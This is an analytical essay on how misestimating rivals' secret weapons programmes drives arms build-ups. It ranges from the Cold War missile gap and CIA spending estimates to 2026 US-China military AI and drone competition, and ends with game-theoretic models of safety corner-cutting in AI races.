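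The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) suggests that a closer look at the bomber gap error might have revealed the limits of Soviet missile production. But US estimators presumed that Moscow had cut back its bombers to build missiles, so correcting the overestimate of bombers helped to support one of missiles.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket. The United States detected nearly all successful test launches and could estimate the missile's range and warhead weight, but it could not see how many missiles Soviet factories were making or where the army was putting them. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the national estimates at the CIA, wrote in February 1961 that the evidence on missile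 numbers was so poor that he would have preferred to give no figures, but he gave them because American defence planners needed them.

The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) reviews the main forecasts. In December 1957 estimators judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they had lowered their forecast for mid-1961 to between 140 and 200 launchers. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the Air Force expected the figure to be near the top of that range, though every agency thought more than 200 unlikely.

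In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, the estimators reported only 10 to 25 operational launchers, which they later decided was still too high. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* cites Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner at the time, who recalled that the 1961 estimate counted exactly four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about 40. His recollection conflicts with the CIA account. The forecast was about 6 to 20 times too high by the September figures and 35 to 50 times too high by Ellsberg's.

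The estimators had some reason for the mistake. They could not search such a large country for launch sites, so finding none did not prove there were none. They also thought Soviet leaders would want many ICBMs quickly, while American bomber bases were still easy to destroy. When they had no evidence about Soviet factories, they often assumed the factories would perform like American ones. But Soviet leaders had apparently decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model.

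Secrecy alone did not make an error of this size inevitable. British intelligence worked from much the same raw information and produced more accurate estimates of the Soviet ICBM force, because its analysts made different assumptions. British estimates of shorter-range missiles, however, were relatively poor for most of the period.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the American mistake. Wohlstetter (1974) points out in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* that Khrushchev did what he could to make the world believe he had more ICBMs than he did. He boasted to American officials in private as well as in public. The bluff gave him some of the influence of a large missile force without the expense, but it also gave his opponents an argument for building a large force of their own.

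The missile gap helps explain why the United States accelerated its missile programmes in the late 1950s, but not why it began them, because Atlas and Polaris were already in development before Sputnik. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. In March 1961, six months before the estimate of Soviet missiles fell sharply, he asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman, a new missile kept in underground silos.

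Washington did not abandon these plans after the correction. It eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines, far more than it needed to match the Soviet count of 1961. By then the programmes had contractors and supporters in Congress, and the Air Force wanted still more missiles. Some of the expansion also made sense without a missile gap, since silos and submarines were harder to destroy than the exposed bomber bases that had worried the estimators. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the scare set patterns that persisted throughout the Cold War. There is stronger evidence that the scare led to earlier deployment than that it determined the number of missiles.

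### The CIA's revision of Soviet spending in 1976

The Soviet government published a single figure for its annual defence spending, which few American analysts believed. The CIA calculated its own. According to the Heritage Foundation, CIA analysts listed Soviet equipment item by item and worked out what each item would cost to make in the United States. They then converted these dollar costs into roubles to measure the burden on the Soviet economy.

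By the mid-1970s this method gave a military burden of about 6 per cent of Soviet national output. Then a CIA analyst and one from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency obtained classified Soviet figures in a covert operation. In 1976 these figures led the CIA to raise its estimate to between 11 and 13 per cent. *Business Week* published the old and new estimates for 1975 in *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977). The row for weapons and construction below shows the totals minus the other items.

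| Soviet defence spending, 1975 | Old estimate (billion roubles) | New estimate (billion roubles) |
|---|---|---|
| Research, development and testing | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Pay, food and personal equipment | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Maintenance and operations | 4.3 | 11.0 |
| Weapons and military construction | 5.5 | 21.0 |
| Total | 27.5 | 52.5 |

The CIA explained that it had raised its estimate of Soviet military spending because it now believed that Soviet arms factories were about half as efficient as it had supposed, not because it had discovered a larger army. It had previously thought that they were much more efficient than the rest of Soviet industry. For example, if analysts count 1,000 tanks and learn that each costs 200,000 roubles rather than 100,000, their estimate of spending doubles from 100 million to 200 million roubles, but the number of tanks stays the same. The same correction makes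 the Soviet economy look weaker, because it has to give up more to produce the same force.

*Business Week* noticed that this explanation did not account for the whole increase. Factories that were half as efficient would double the cost of weapons, but the estimate for weapons and construction had nearly quadrupled. Some of the difference might therefore have come from weapons that were better or more numerous than the CIA had believed. Soviet armoured vehicles that Israel captured in the 1973 war had turned out to be unexpectedly sophisticated. The CIA is unlikely to have missed enough missiles and submarines to explain the gap, because satellites could photograph launch sites and shipyards, so an error about quality is more plausible.

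The new percentage was also ambiguous evidence of Soviet intentions. A government that spends 12 per cent of its national output on arms may be unusually determined, have wasteful factories, or both. American politicians usually preferred the alarming reading. President Reagan told the United Nations that a country's military spending was important as "a measure of its intentions", and cited CIA estimates to support his own budget increases. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said in 1983, "You've got to build your budget on the Russian budget." A US budget set to match Soviet spending would have included the portion that was due to Soviet inefficiency.

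Soviet military spending was 50 per cent above America's in 1976, measured by what it would have cost to reproduce Soviet forces in the United States. A later CIA paper put the gap at about 15 per cent by 1983, when Soviet costs were $235 billion and American outlays were $204 billion. American spending had accelerated while Soviet growth slowed.

The CIA was late to notice that growth in Soviet defence spending had slowed. *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) still put growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year for 1970 to 1976. Nearly a decade later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed that the slowdown had begun in 1974. The Soviet build-up was therefore already slowing while Americans were debating the doubled estimate of its burden.

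This episode probably accounts for little of the American build-up. The 1976 revision corrected an underestimate, and the dollar comparison had already shown that the Soviet effort was larger than the American one. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 would have strengthened the case for more spending whatever the CIA believed about rouble prices. The estimates also did not settle the argument in Washington. Politicians still picked the figures that suited the budget they wanted, and the Pentagon's figures were consistently higher than the CIA's. The doubled estimate of the Soviet defence burden probably did more to help advocates of a build-up make their case than to change anyone's mind.

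### Wohlstetter's case against overestimation

By the early 1970s, many critics of American policy believed that Washington always overestimated Soviet forces, built too much in response and so provoked the Soviet Union to build more. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, tested the claim about overestimation. He collected 51 forecasts that American defence secretaries had made between 1962 and 1971, each giving a range for the number of Soviet missiles or bombers, and compared them with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the dates the forecasts covered.

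| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Forecasts whose top figure exceeded reality | Average midpoint as a share of reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 2 | 67 per cent |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 3 | 74 per cent |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 2 | 91 per cent |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 2 | 77 per cent |

The midpoint was too high in only two of the 51 cases. The missile forecasts look even worse if we exclude launchers already in service or under construction, which American analysts could count. The midpoints then predicted only about a third of the actual increase in ICBMs and about half of the increase in submarine-launched missiles.

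Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had led officials to underestimate Soviet forces instead. Officials also assumed that Soviet leaders shared a view popular in America, that a country needed only enough missiles to destroy a few of its enemy's cities. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said there was no sign that Moscow wanted a nuclear force as large as America's. Between October 1966 and October 1967 the number of operational Soviet ICBM launchers rose from 340 to 720. Officials predicted that the build-up would slow, but it did not.

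American spending did not follow the pattern of a spiral either. Wohlstetter found that budgets for strategic forces fell steeply after a high plateau between 1956 and 1961. He also questioned whether overestimating a rival must make a government spend more. If the rival's expected force is large enough, competing may look pointless, and McNamara used a similar argument against building a large missile defence. A government that underestimates its rival may also start an ambitious programme it would have thought futile if it had known more.

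The best-known reply came from Paul C. Warnke, a former defence official who compared the United States and the Soviet Union to "apes on a treadmill". His grandson Warnke (2019), in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, explains that the elder Warnke did not dispute the numbers but thought it senseless to compete for a lead in nuclear weapons. His example of each side copying the other began in the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union moved towards missile defences. The United States built its own and put several warheads on each missile to overwhelm the Soviet defences. The Soviet Union then began to do the same. Since the Americans knew about the Soviet defences, this is better evidence that they reacted to Soviet programmes than that they reacted to secrecy.

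An article in the New York Review of Books also disputed the numbers, arguing that the Soviet threat had seldom exceeded the "worst case" in American estimates. That conflicts with Wohlstetter's sample, in which the highest estimate was usually below the actual number, although the article covered 20 years and a wider range of threats.

Wohlstetter's test has weaknesses. Many of his forecasts covered the same weapons in overlapping years, so they are not 51 independent tests. He counted launchers and bombers but not warheads, which the United States was multiplying in the early 1970s. His budget figures started from a peak, and a government that has just bought a large missile force can spend less for several years without becoming weaker. His sample begins in 1962, so it leaves out the earlier American build-up. If Soviet leaders built so many missiles partly to catch up, the exaggerated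 estimates of the 1950s may have helped cause the growth that American officials underestimated in the 1960s.

American estimates of Soviet forces also became too high again. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the Russian arms control researcher Pavel Podvig cites projections from the 1970s of up to 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. The force peaked at about half that number. He concludes that the United States seriously overestimated what Soviet missiles could do, including their ability to destroy American missiles in their silos. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) accepted that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but thought it not unreasonable for two main adversaries that followed each other's weapons programmes so closely.

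### Mistaken and justified build-ups

The worst forecasts in these cases were guesses about a rival's plans. Germany had excellent shipyards and the Soviet Union had a working ICBM, but neither used its capacity as fast as its rivals expected. In the 1960s American officials made the opposite mistake and assumed that the Soviet Union would leave its capacity unused. Espionage or photographs could correct an estimate of what existed, but they helped less with decisions the rival had not yet made or might reverse.

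A build-up based on a wrong forecast is not necessarily a mistake, since a state that overestimates its rival may still buy weapons it needs. The political scientist Charles Glaser calls it suboptimal arming when a state's decision to build is "poorly matched to its security environment", as quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The standard is whether the state needed the weapons, which depends on the rival's real forces and aims, the alternatives, and the rival's likely response. A state can therefore estimate its rival correctly and still buy weapons that leave it less safe.

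Britain's contingent ships are a borderline case of suboptimal arming. Germany had ten dreadnoughts in 1912, so Britain could have managed without the extra ships that year, but Germany went on building and the two countries were at war in 1914. The ships came earlier than necessary, though they were not clearly wasted. The American missile programme is a stronger candidate. The United States had good reason to replace vulnerable bombers with missiles in silos and submarines, but the size of the force is much harder to justify, given that the Soviet Union had only a handful of ICBMs in 1961.

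A build-up that looks unnecessary in hindsight may have been reasonable given what officials could have known at the time. American scientists began the atomic bomb project largely because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a full-scale effort. The Bulletin article argues that the scientists were right to press ahead in 1942 given the little they knew, even though better intelligence could have reduced the need for the project.

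No government in these cases returned to its earlier plans after discovering that it had misjudged a rival's secret programme. Britain completed its eight ships, and the United States kept building missiles after the satellite count. Perhaps the estimates were never the main reason for these weapons, or perhaps contracts and political promises made it too hard to stop. It is hard to tell from the record which explanation is right.

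The cases are also a biased sample. Historians study 1909 and the missile gap because people panicked and the panic turned out to be wrong. Wohlstetter complained of a "substantial academic industry" devoted to explaining the missile gap, while a decade of underestimates attracted little notice. Even during the missile gap, American estimators greatly underestimated the number of shorter-range missiles the Soviet Union was aiming at Europe. By 1963 that error was roughly as large as the overestimate of ICBMs, but no comparable scare followed. A fair study of how often secrecy leads to arms races would have to sample hidden programmes instead of famous scares, including programmes that rivals underestimated, ignored or judged correctly.

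## How the United States and China have responded to each other's military AI

Nobody yet knows whether the United States and China are exaggerating each other's military AI. That makes their rivalry a less biased case than the famous scares, but a harder one to judge, because the archives are closed and most of the public evidence comes from unnamed officials, government documents and outside researchers.

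### The Beijing parade and the Ohio factory

After Chinese forces paraded their autonomous drones in September 2025, the Pentagon concluded that its own combat drone programme was behind, according to three anonymous American defence and intelligence officials cited in a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. The officials also thought Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones. American officials then pressed defence companies to move faster. One defence official said the drone maker Anduril started production early as part of an effort to close the gap with China.

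Anduril's aircraft is the YFQ-44A Fury, a jet-powered drone that flies alongside crewed fighters. In January 2025 the company announced a factory in Ohio that would begin production in July 2026. Defense One's *Anduril* (2026) reported in March that work would start within days, and on 23 March the company announced that it had begun (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins*, 2026). The first Ohio-built Fury came off the production line on 27 July, Defense News (2026) reported.

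Anduril gained three to four months by starting early. Even at its initial goal of 50 aircraft a year, it would build only about 17 in four months, and a new production line with about 30 workers was probably slower. The Air Force wants 100 to 150 drones of this kind in its first batch and eventually 1,000. If the parade caused the early start, it had little measurable effect on the size of the American force.

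### The memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a much broader order, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026), which told every part of the armed forces to become "AI-first". It was one of three AI and technology memoranda issued that day, and a speech followed on 12 January, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

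He set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. Three concern fighting: Swarm Forge tests new ways to fight with and against AI, Agent Network develops AI agents that help plan and manage battles, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two are for intelligence. The last two would give the department's three million staff commercial AI models and agents.

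Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, and he ordered that, within 180 days, contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". He considered moving too slowly more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", which usually means that an AI does not behave quite as its makers intended.

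A Chinese analyst could learn a lot about American priorities from this memorandum but little about the weapons. One intelligence project, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence about technology into weapons "in hours not years". The other, Project Grant, would change deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure", which could describe a computer model or a campaign of cyberattacks. Hegseth also ordered the initiatives in the memorandum's classified annex to speed up. Beijing therefore knows that secret American AI projects exist and are accelerating, but not what they are, so a cautious analyst has no obvious upper limit when estimating what they can do.

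Hegseth used the word "race" five times, but the phrase "AI arms race" only once, in an instruction to make software components easy to replace. He referred to "adversaries" without naming China, and claimed that the United States was ahead of them in bringing AI into its forces. This does not strictly contradict the Pentagon's reported conclusion after the parade, since a country can lead in military AI generally and lag in one kind of aircraft. But officials used both the claimed lead and the reported lag to justify moving faster, so neither is good evidence of why they chose that policy.

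### From the budget request to the end of 2026

In April the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, DAWG, in fiscal 2027. The Air Force separately asked to raise spending on drones like the Fury from $891 million to $1.431 billion, and planned to buy more than 150 before fiscal 2031, according to Army Recognition (2026). In June it awarded contracts for the aircraft to Anduril and General Atomics. It bought the flight software separately so that it could update the software or the aircraft without changing the other, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. In July a Fury fired an inert missile at a simulated target, the programme's first live-fire test.

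Congress acted more slowly and by mid-November had approved none of the DAWG money. In December President Trump was still pressing for his $1.5 trillion defence budget. The American response to Chinese military AI in 2026 therefore consisted of one hurried factory, several contracts for a drone programme that the Air Force had begun years earlier, many internal orders and a very large funding request.

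### What Chinese officials and officers say

Evidence from China is thinner. CSET noted in 2024 that the Chinese military had released no official guidance on how it would fight a war with AI and kept its definitions vague on purpose. Outsiders rely on the thousands of commentaries, reports and journal articles that its strategists and academics have published, which are only indirect evidence of official policy.

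The most direct evidence concerns Replicator, an August 2023 Pentagon initiative to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. That month, American commanders in the Pacific began talking about turning the Taiwan Strait into a "Hellscape" for an invading fleet. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026) collected Chinese reactions for the US Naval War College. China's defence ministry spokesman said that advocates of the idea should prepare to "burn in hell", and the military's main media outlet called the United States a "paper tiger".

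Chinese military experts took the plans more seriously. Many agreed that large numbers of cheap drones would be one of the keys to future war. Some suspected that Washington also wanted to weaken Beijing's will to act against Taiwan and force it into costly reactions. They suggested laser weapons for ships, better intelligence and electronic warfare, and attacks on American supply lines. Easton judges that Chinese leaders find the ideas worrying but are probably not convinced that the United States has made them work.

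If Beijing followed the experts' proposals and answered American drones with lasers and jammers, its own drone fleet might not grow, and a comparison of drone fleets could miss the response. But a proposal's appearance in a defence journal does not mean that China has adopted it, and Easton's summary does not link any of these ideas to a programme that China has started.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey for the American research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 publications linked to the Chinese military. Much of the writing was about using AI to speed up the steps from finding a target to destroying it. The military's most ambitious goal is to match or exceed American forces by the middle of the century. One professor at a Chinese military university wrote of creating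 a "new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries, which sounds more like ambition than fear. Other writers complained of too little data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who do not understand AI.

Wang and colleagues warn that academic journals may not reflect what Chinese units do. Their sample also ends in July 2025, before the parade and the American memorandum. For later reactions, outsiders depend mainly on government spokespeople and a few scholars.

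On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked China's defence ministry about American demands that technology companies allow unrestricted military use of their AI, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Hegseth's memorandum had ordered such terms in contracts. Jiang Bin, the ministry's spokesman, warned that giving algorithms power over life and death could lead to a disaster like the one in the film *The Terminator*, and opposed using AI to seek absolute military hegemony (Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*). TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* adds that American forces had already used AI extensively in offensives.

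Jiang may have been speaking mostly to foreigners. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of AI escaping human control in Chinese military publications, although officers may have become more worried after July 2025. Either way, Jiang was responding to public American demands rather than to something Washington had hidden.

Each government blames the other for starting the competition in AI cyberattacks. In early March, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about American plans to use AI tools to search China's power grids for weaknesses. The reporter quoted a person familiar with the Pentagon's position, who called the plans "a response to what's coming out of China". The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks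 on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

Qi Haotian, a scholar at Peking University, gives the clearest Chinese account of mutual fear. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* (2026), he writes that both countries invest faster because they fear falling behind, and that each tends to see the other's new deployments as pressure to catch up. But he thinks "security dilemma" is too mild a term, because both sides also want to use AI to change the balance in their own favour. If he is right, better information could reduce the fear but not the desire for an advantage. He does not name a Chinese programme that began because of an American one.

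American institutions chose and translated much of this material, often because they were looking for Chinese reactions to the United States. They are less likely to translate articles about Chinese soldiers' needs or rivalries between China's military services, so the published record may make China look more preoccupied with the United States than it is.

### Did fear of the rival cause the build-up?

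The Air Force had planned most of its drone programme before the parade. The dates come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2024), Airforce Technology and Defense News.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Five American companies receive initial contracts |
| April 2024 | Anduril and General Atomics win contracts for test aircraft; the Air Force plans a production decision in fiscal 2026 |
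| January 2025 | Anduril announces its factory, to start production in July 2026 |
| August 2025 | The General Atomics aircraft makes its first flight |
| September 2025 | China displays its drones in Beijing |
| October 2025 | The Fury makes its first flight |
| March 2026 | Anduril starts production in Ohio |
| June 2026 | The Air Force awards production contracts, in fiscal 2026 as planned |

The Air Force made its production decision in the year it had chosen well before the parade. Of the later steps, only the factory's start date clearly moved earlier, and Anduril had its own reasons to hurry. In March it was still competing with General Atomics for the contract, and a working production line would have strengthened its bid. The Air Force had not yet said how many drones it would buy. Anduril also hopes to build up to 150 aircraft a year, so it profits if officials believe that China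 is ahead. This does not show that Anduril lobbied to persuade them of that, and the official who linked the early start to China may still be right about the government's motive.

Each country can point to an earlier step by the other. The drones at the Beijing parade may have been a Chinese response to American ones, since Boeing first flew a drone of the same type, the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, in February 2021. In 2022, a year before the Pentagon announced Replicator, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress to speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces", according to the introduction to a translated naval article by Zhang (2024), *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*. When Replicator was announced, analysts told Lau, in *Is US replicating what China’s been doing for a decade*, that it resembled what China was already doing.

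Replicator is the best evidence that concern about China led to an American drone programme, but it is poor evidence that opacity causes arms racing. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, said it would help overcome China's biggest advantage, "more ships, more missiles, more people" (The Japan Times (2023)). She was responding to strength that Washington could see, since most ships can be counted in satellite images and China's population is publicly known.

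The later jump in the drone budget came from the DAWG request, which Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) describes as a direct response to Replicator's failures. Some of Replicator's drones had technical faults, and others were too expensive or too slow to build. The Pentagon also lacked software that could command large numbers of different drones. Replicator had no budget line of its own, and it was folded into DAWG in late 2025. The Pentagon still wanted the drones because of China, but the size of the 2027 request reflects how little Replicator had delivered.

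The doubts that Easton found among Chinese officials were therefore reasonable. An analyst in Beijing who discounted the boasts of 2023 would have judged American drones more accurately than one who believed them. The same analyst might now discount the much larger request of 2026, but could be wrong to do so.

Commercial technology explains much of the January memorandum, though fear of China may explain why Hegseth wanted to move quickly. He wrote that the accelerating pace of American commercial AI was fuelling the race, and his 30-day deadline depends on when American companies release their models, not on new Chinese weapons.

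The war in Ukraine gave both countries the same reason to buy drones. Analysts told Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post in 2023 that Replicator built on lessons from the war, and DroneXL (2026) attributes growing American interest in unmanned aircraft to battlefield results in Ukraine and elsewhere. If Washington and Beijing draw the same lesson from the war, both will spend more on drones even if neither is reacting to the other. The war explains the interest in cheap drones better than it explains the Fury, a jet meant to accompany advanced fighters. The 2026 conflict with Iran may also have strengthened the case for cheap drones, but it came too late to explain the Pentagon's decisions between 2023 and 2025.

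On this evidence, the rivalry with China gave the United States a reason to want autonomous drones, and the parade probably helped bring one factory forward by a few months. The case that secrecy mattered is weaker. Proving it would require comparing the Pentagon's estimates of Chinese drones from before and after the parade and knowing which was more accurate, but those estimates are classified.

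### The dispute over the word "race"

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write American policy on autonomous weapons, argued that there was no AI arms race by Wallace's definition. Bloomberg Government had counted about $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7 per cent of the total. Scharre thought this was far too little to count as an arms race, and preferred to call the competition a security dilemma.

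He still held this view in October 2025, when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He put AI at about 1 per cent of American defence spending and said this was "not even a priority", despite what senior officials claimed. He described the competition as a contest to adopt AI, and argued that a lead of 6 to 12 months for American laboratories means little if the American military is five or ten years behind them in using it.

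Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons, objects to the term for another reason. He told the New York Times that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that "we don't talk about an electricity arms race". The comparison is useful against claims that every AI advance is a weapon, but countries can still race to build weapons with a general-purpose technology. Britain and Germany used steel throughout their economies before 1914 and still raced to build steel battleships. States could similarly race to build autonomous drones without racing in AI as a whole.

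The fiscal 2027 defence request came six months after Scharre's interview, and whether it overturns his argument depends on what counts as AI. The $1.5 trillion request includes $9 billion for research on AI techniques and for building AI into weapons, a share of 0.6 per cent, which is slightly below the share he cited for 2020. Adding command systems and computing infrastructure raises the share to 3.9 per cent, and adding drones and defences against them raises it to 8.9 per cent.

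Estimates of the growth rate vary just as much. Bloomberg's $5 billion is probably most comparable to the $9 billion figure, which would mean growth of about 9 per cent a year since 2020 before adjusting for inflation, just below Wallace's threshold of 10. If it should be compared to $58.5 billion instead, the rate is 42 per cent a year. Growth can also cross the threshold for ordinary reasons. The Air Force's request for drones like the Fury was 61 per cent higher than the year before, largely because the programme was moving from experiments to production, which costs more in any aircraft programme.

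Wallace's definition is based on what governments spend, not what they request. If Congress approves only a few billion dollars for DAWG, the American figures will show much less evidence of a race.

The test cannot be completed for China because the only detailed estimate of its military AI purchases is CSET's incomplete figure of $1.6 billion for 2020. If that figure grew by 10 per cent a year, it would have reached $2.8 billion by 2026. Some researchers claim that China's spending is comparable to that of the United States. If China now matches the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomy in fiscal 2026, its spending has grown by about 42 per cent a year. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say which growth rate is closer to the truth. China's official defence budget grew by 7 per cent in 2026, which is below Wallace's threshold, but AI spending could have grown several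 times faster without showing up in the total.

A race in software might not show up even in complete military accounts. In 2021, Scharre described how rivals could fall into an "arms race in speed", each handing more decisions to machines because the other had done so. Changing a setting to let a drone fire without waiting for its operator may cost almost nothing, so two armies could do this to thousands of drones in a year without any unusual growth in spending.

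The evidence supports describing this as a military competition in which both governments want an advantage and at least one has asked for a very large increase in spending on drones. It does not justify Hegseth's term "AI arms race" in Wallace's sense. It also no longer justifies Scharre's "clearly not an arms race", because American spending requests have grown so much since he said it and the Chinese figures are missing.

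### Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have responded to each other's drones much faster, and with better information, than the United States and China have responded to each other's military AI. Ukraine used cheap remote-controlled drones to make up for its shortage of conventional weapons, and they eventually killed more soldiers than artillery did. Both armies then jammed the radio links between drones and their pilots. A drone that can find its own target does not need the link, so jamming gave both sides a reason to add autonomy. Human pilots originally controlled Russia's Lancet attack drone, but it now has autonomous targeting features, and some Ukrainian drones have gained similar abilities. Scharre cautioned in October 2025 that people still controlled most of the drones on the front.

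Secrecy is not the main reason for the contest between Russia and Ukraine, since each army sees the other's drones every day, can examine the wreckage, and knows the other is hostile. Russia's interest in autonomy also began before the full-scale invasion of 2022. In 2014 its military planners set a goal of making 30 per cent of its combat power autonomous by 2025. The case shows that two sides can build up rapidly in response to weapons they can see. It does not show that secrecy is harmless between the United States and China, because countries at peace have less information and more time.

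The war may also be speeding up competition elsewhere. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars are likely to accelerate military AI competition by showing what the technology can do and spreading it to other countries. They say China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. If they are right, better information about AI weapons increases demand for them, because governments that had doubted their value see them work. They do not estimate the size of this effect.

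## How uncertainty about AI progress affects risk-taking and the temptation to strike

A government that overestimates a rival's military AI may buy drones it does not need. It may also field a system before it is safe, attack the rival's AI programme, or enlarge its own nuclear arsenal because it thinks the rival's AI can find its missiles. Researchers study these dangers mainly with mathematical models and tabletop games, since there is very little real behaviour to examine so far.

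### Cutting corners to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team, which could be a company or a country, has a fixed capability for building AI and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins.

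The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team values a rival's success the same as a disaster.

Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in skill usually outweigh anything a team could gain by dropping its precautions. With two teams, the choice of safety depends on what they know:

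- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose μ ÷ 2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x ÷ (1 + e).
- If both capabilities are public, the leading team chooses its lead divided by e.

No team can choose more than 1. The model's formulas then give these chances of a disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
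|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19 per cent | 23 per cent |

Suppose two bitter enemies have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7, with μ at 2. If each knows only its own capability, the leader knows it is strong and chooses a safety level of 0.9, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that its rival could overtake it by dropping every precaution, so it cuts its safety level to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. But if the rival's capability is only 0.3, making both public lets the leader take every precaution, and the risk falls from 10 per cent to zero.

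Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. This conclusion is too broad to justify secrecy between states, because the safest condition requires a team not to know its own capability, and a government cannot arrange that by hiding its programmes from foreigners. Hiding programmes corresponds to the condition in which each side knows only its own capability. Compared with that condition, disclosure raises the risk in two rows of the table, lowers it in one and makes no difference in the other.

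The number of competitors can matter more than secrecy. When five teams compete instead of two, with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the risk is about 67 per cent whether or not capabilities are public.

The model leaves no room for luck, because the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a version with two states. Each state's chance of winning is

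1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is its score minus its rival's, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 10 and 99 per cent when m is 50.

In this version, disclosure can make states either less or more likely to cut corners. A state that learns it is far behind has little reason to cut corners, since it would probably lose anyway. Two states that learn they are level each have a strong reason to do so, because a little extra speed could win the race. Disclosure makes the race safer overall when luck matters a great deal, because even level states then gain little from cutting corners, but more dangerous when a small lead is decisive and enmity is high.

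At the settings Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, secrecy becomes safer than disclosure once m passes 6, the point at which a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65 per cent chance of winning. However, disclosure need not add much risk. If the higher score always wins, the risk at these settings is about 49 per cent under the earlier model's formulas, whether capabilities are secret or public.

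In both models, disclosure is complete and truthful and does not help the rival catch up. A real government that explained how its AI works would probably narrow the gap, and close races are the ones in which disclosure does harm. Publishing a budget would reveal so little about capability that it might neither narrow the gap nor do harm.

Telling a rival that it is far behind could also backfire if the two are bitter enemies. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a race in which a lagging state that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the team's work as showing that a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high.

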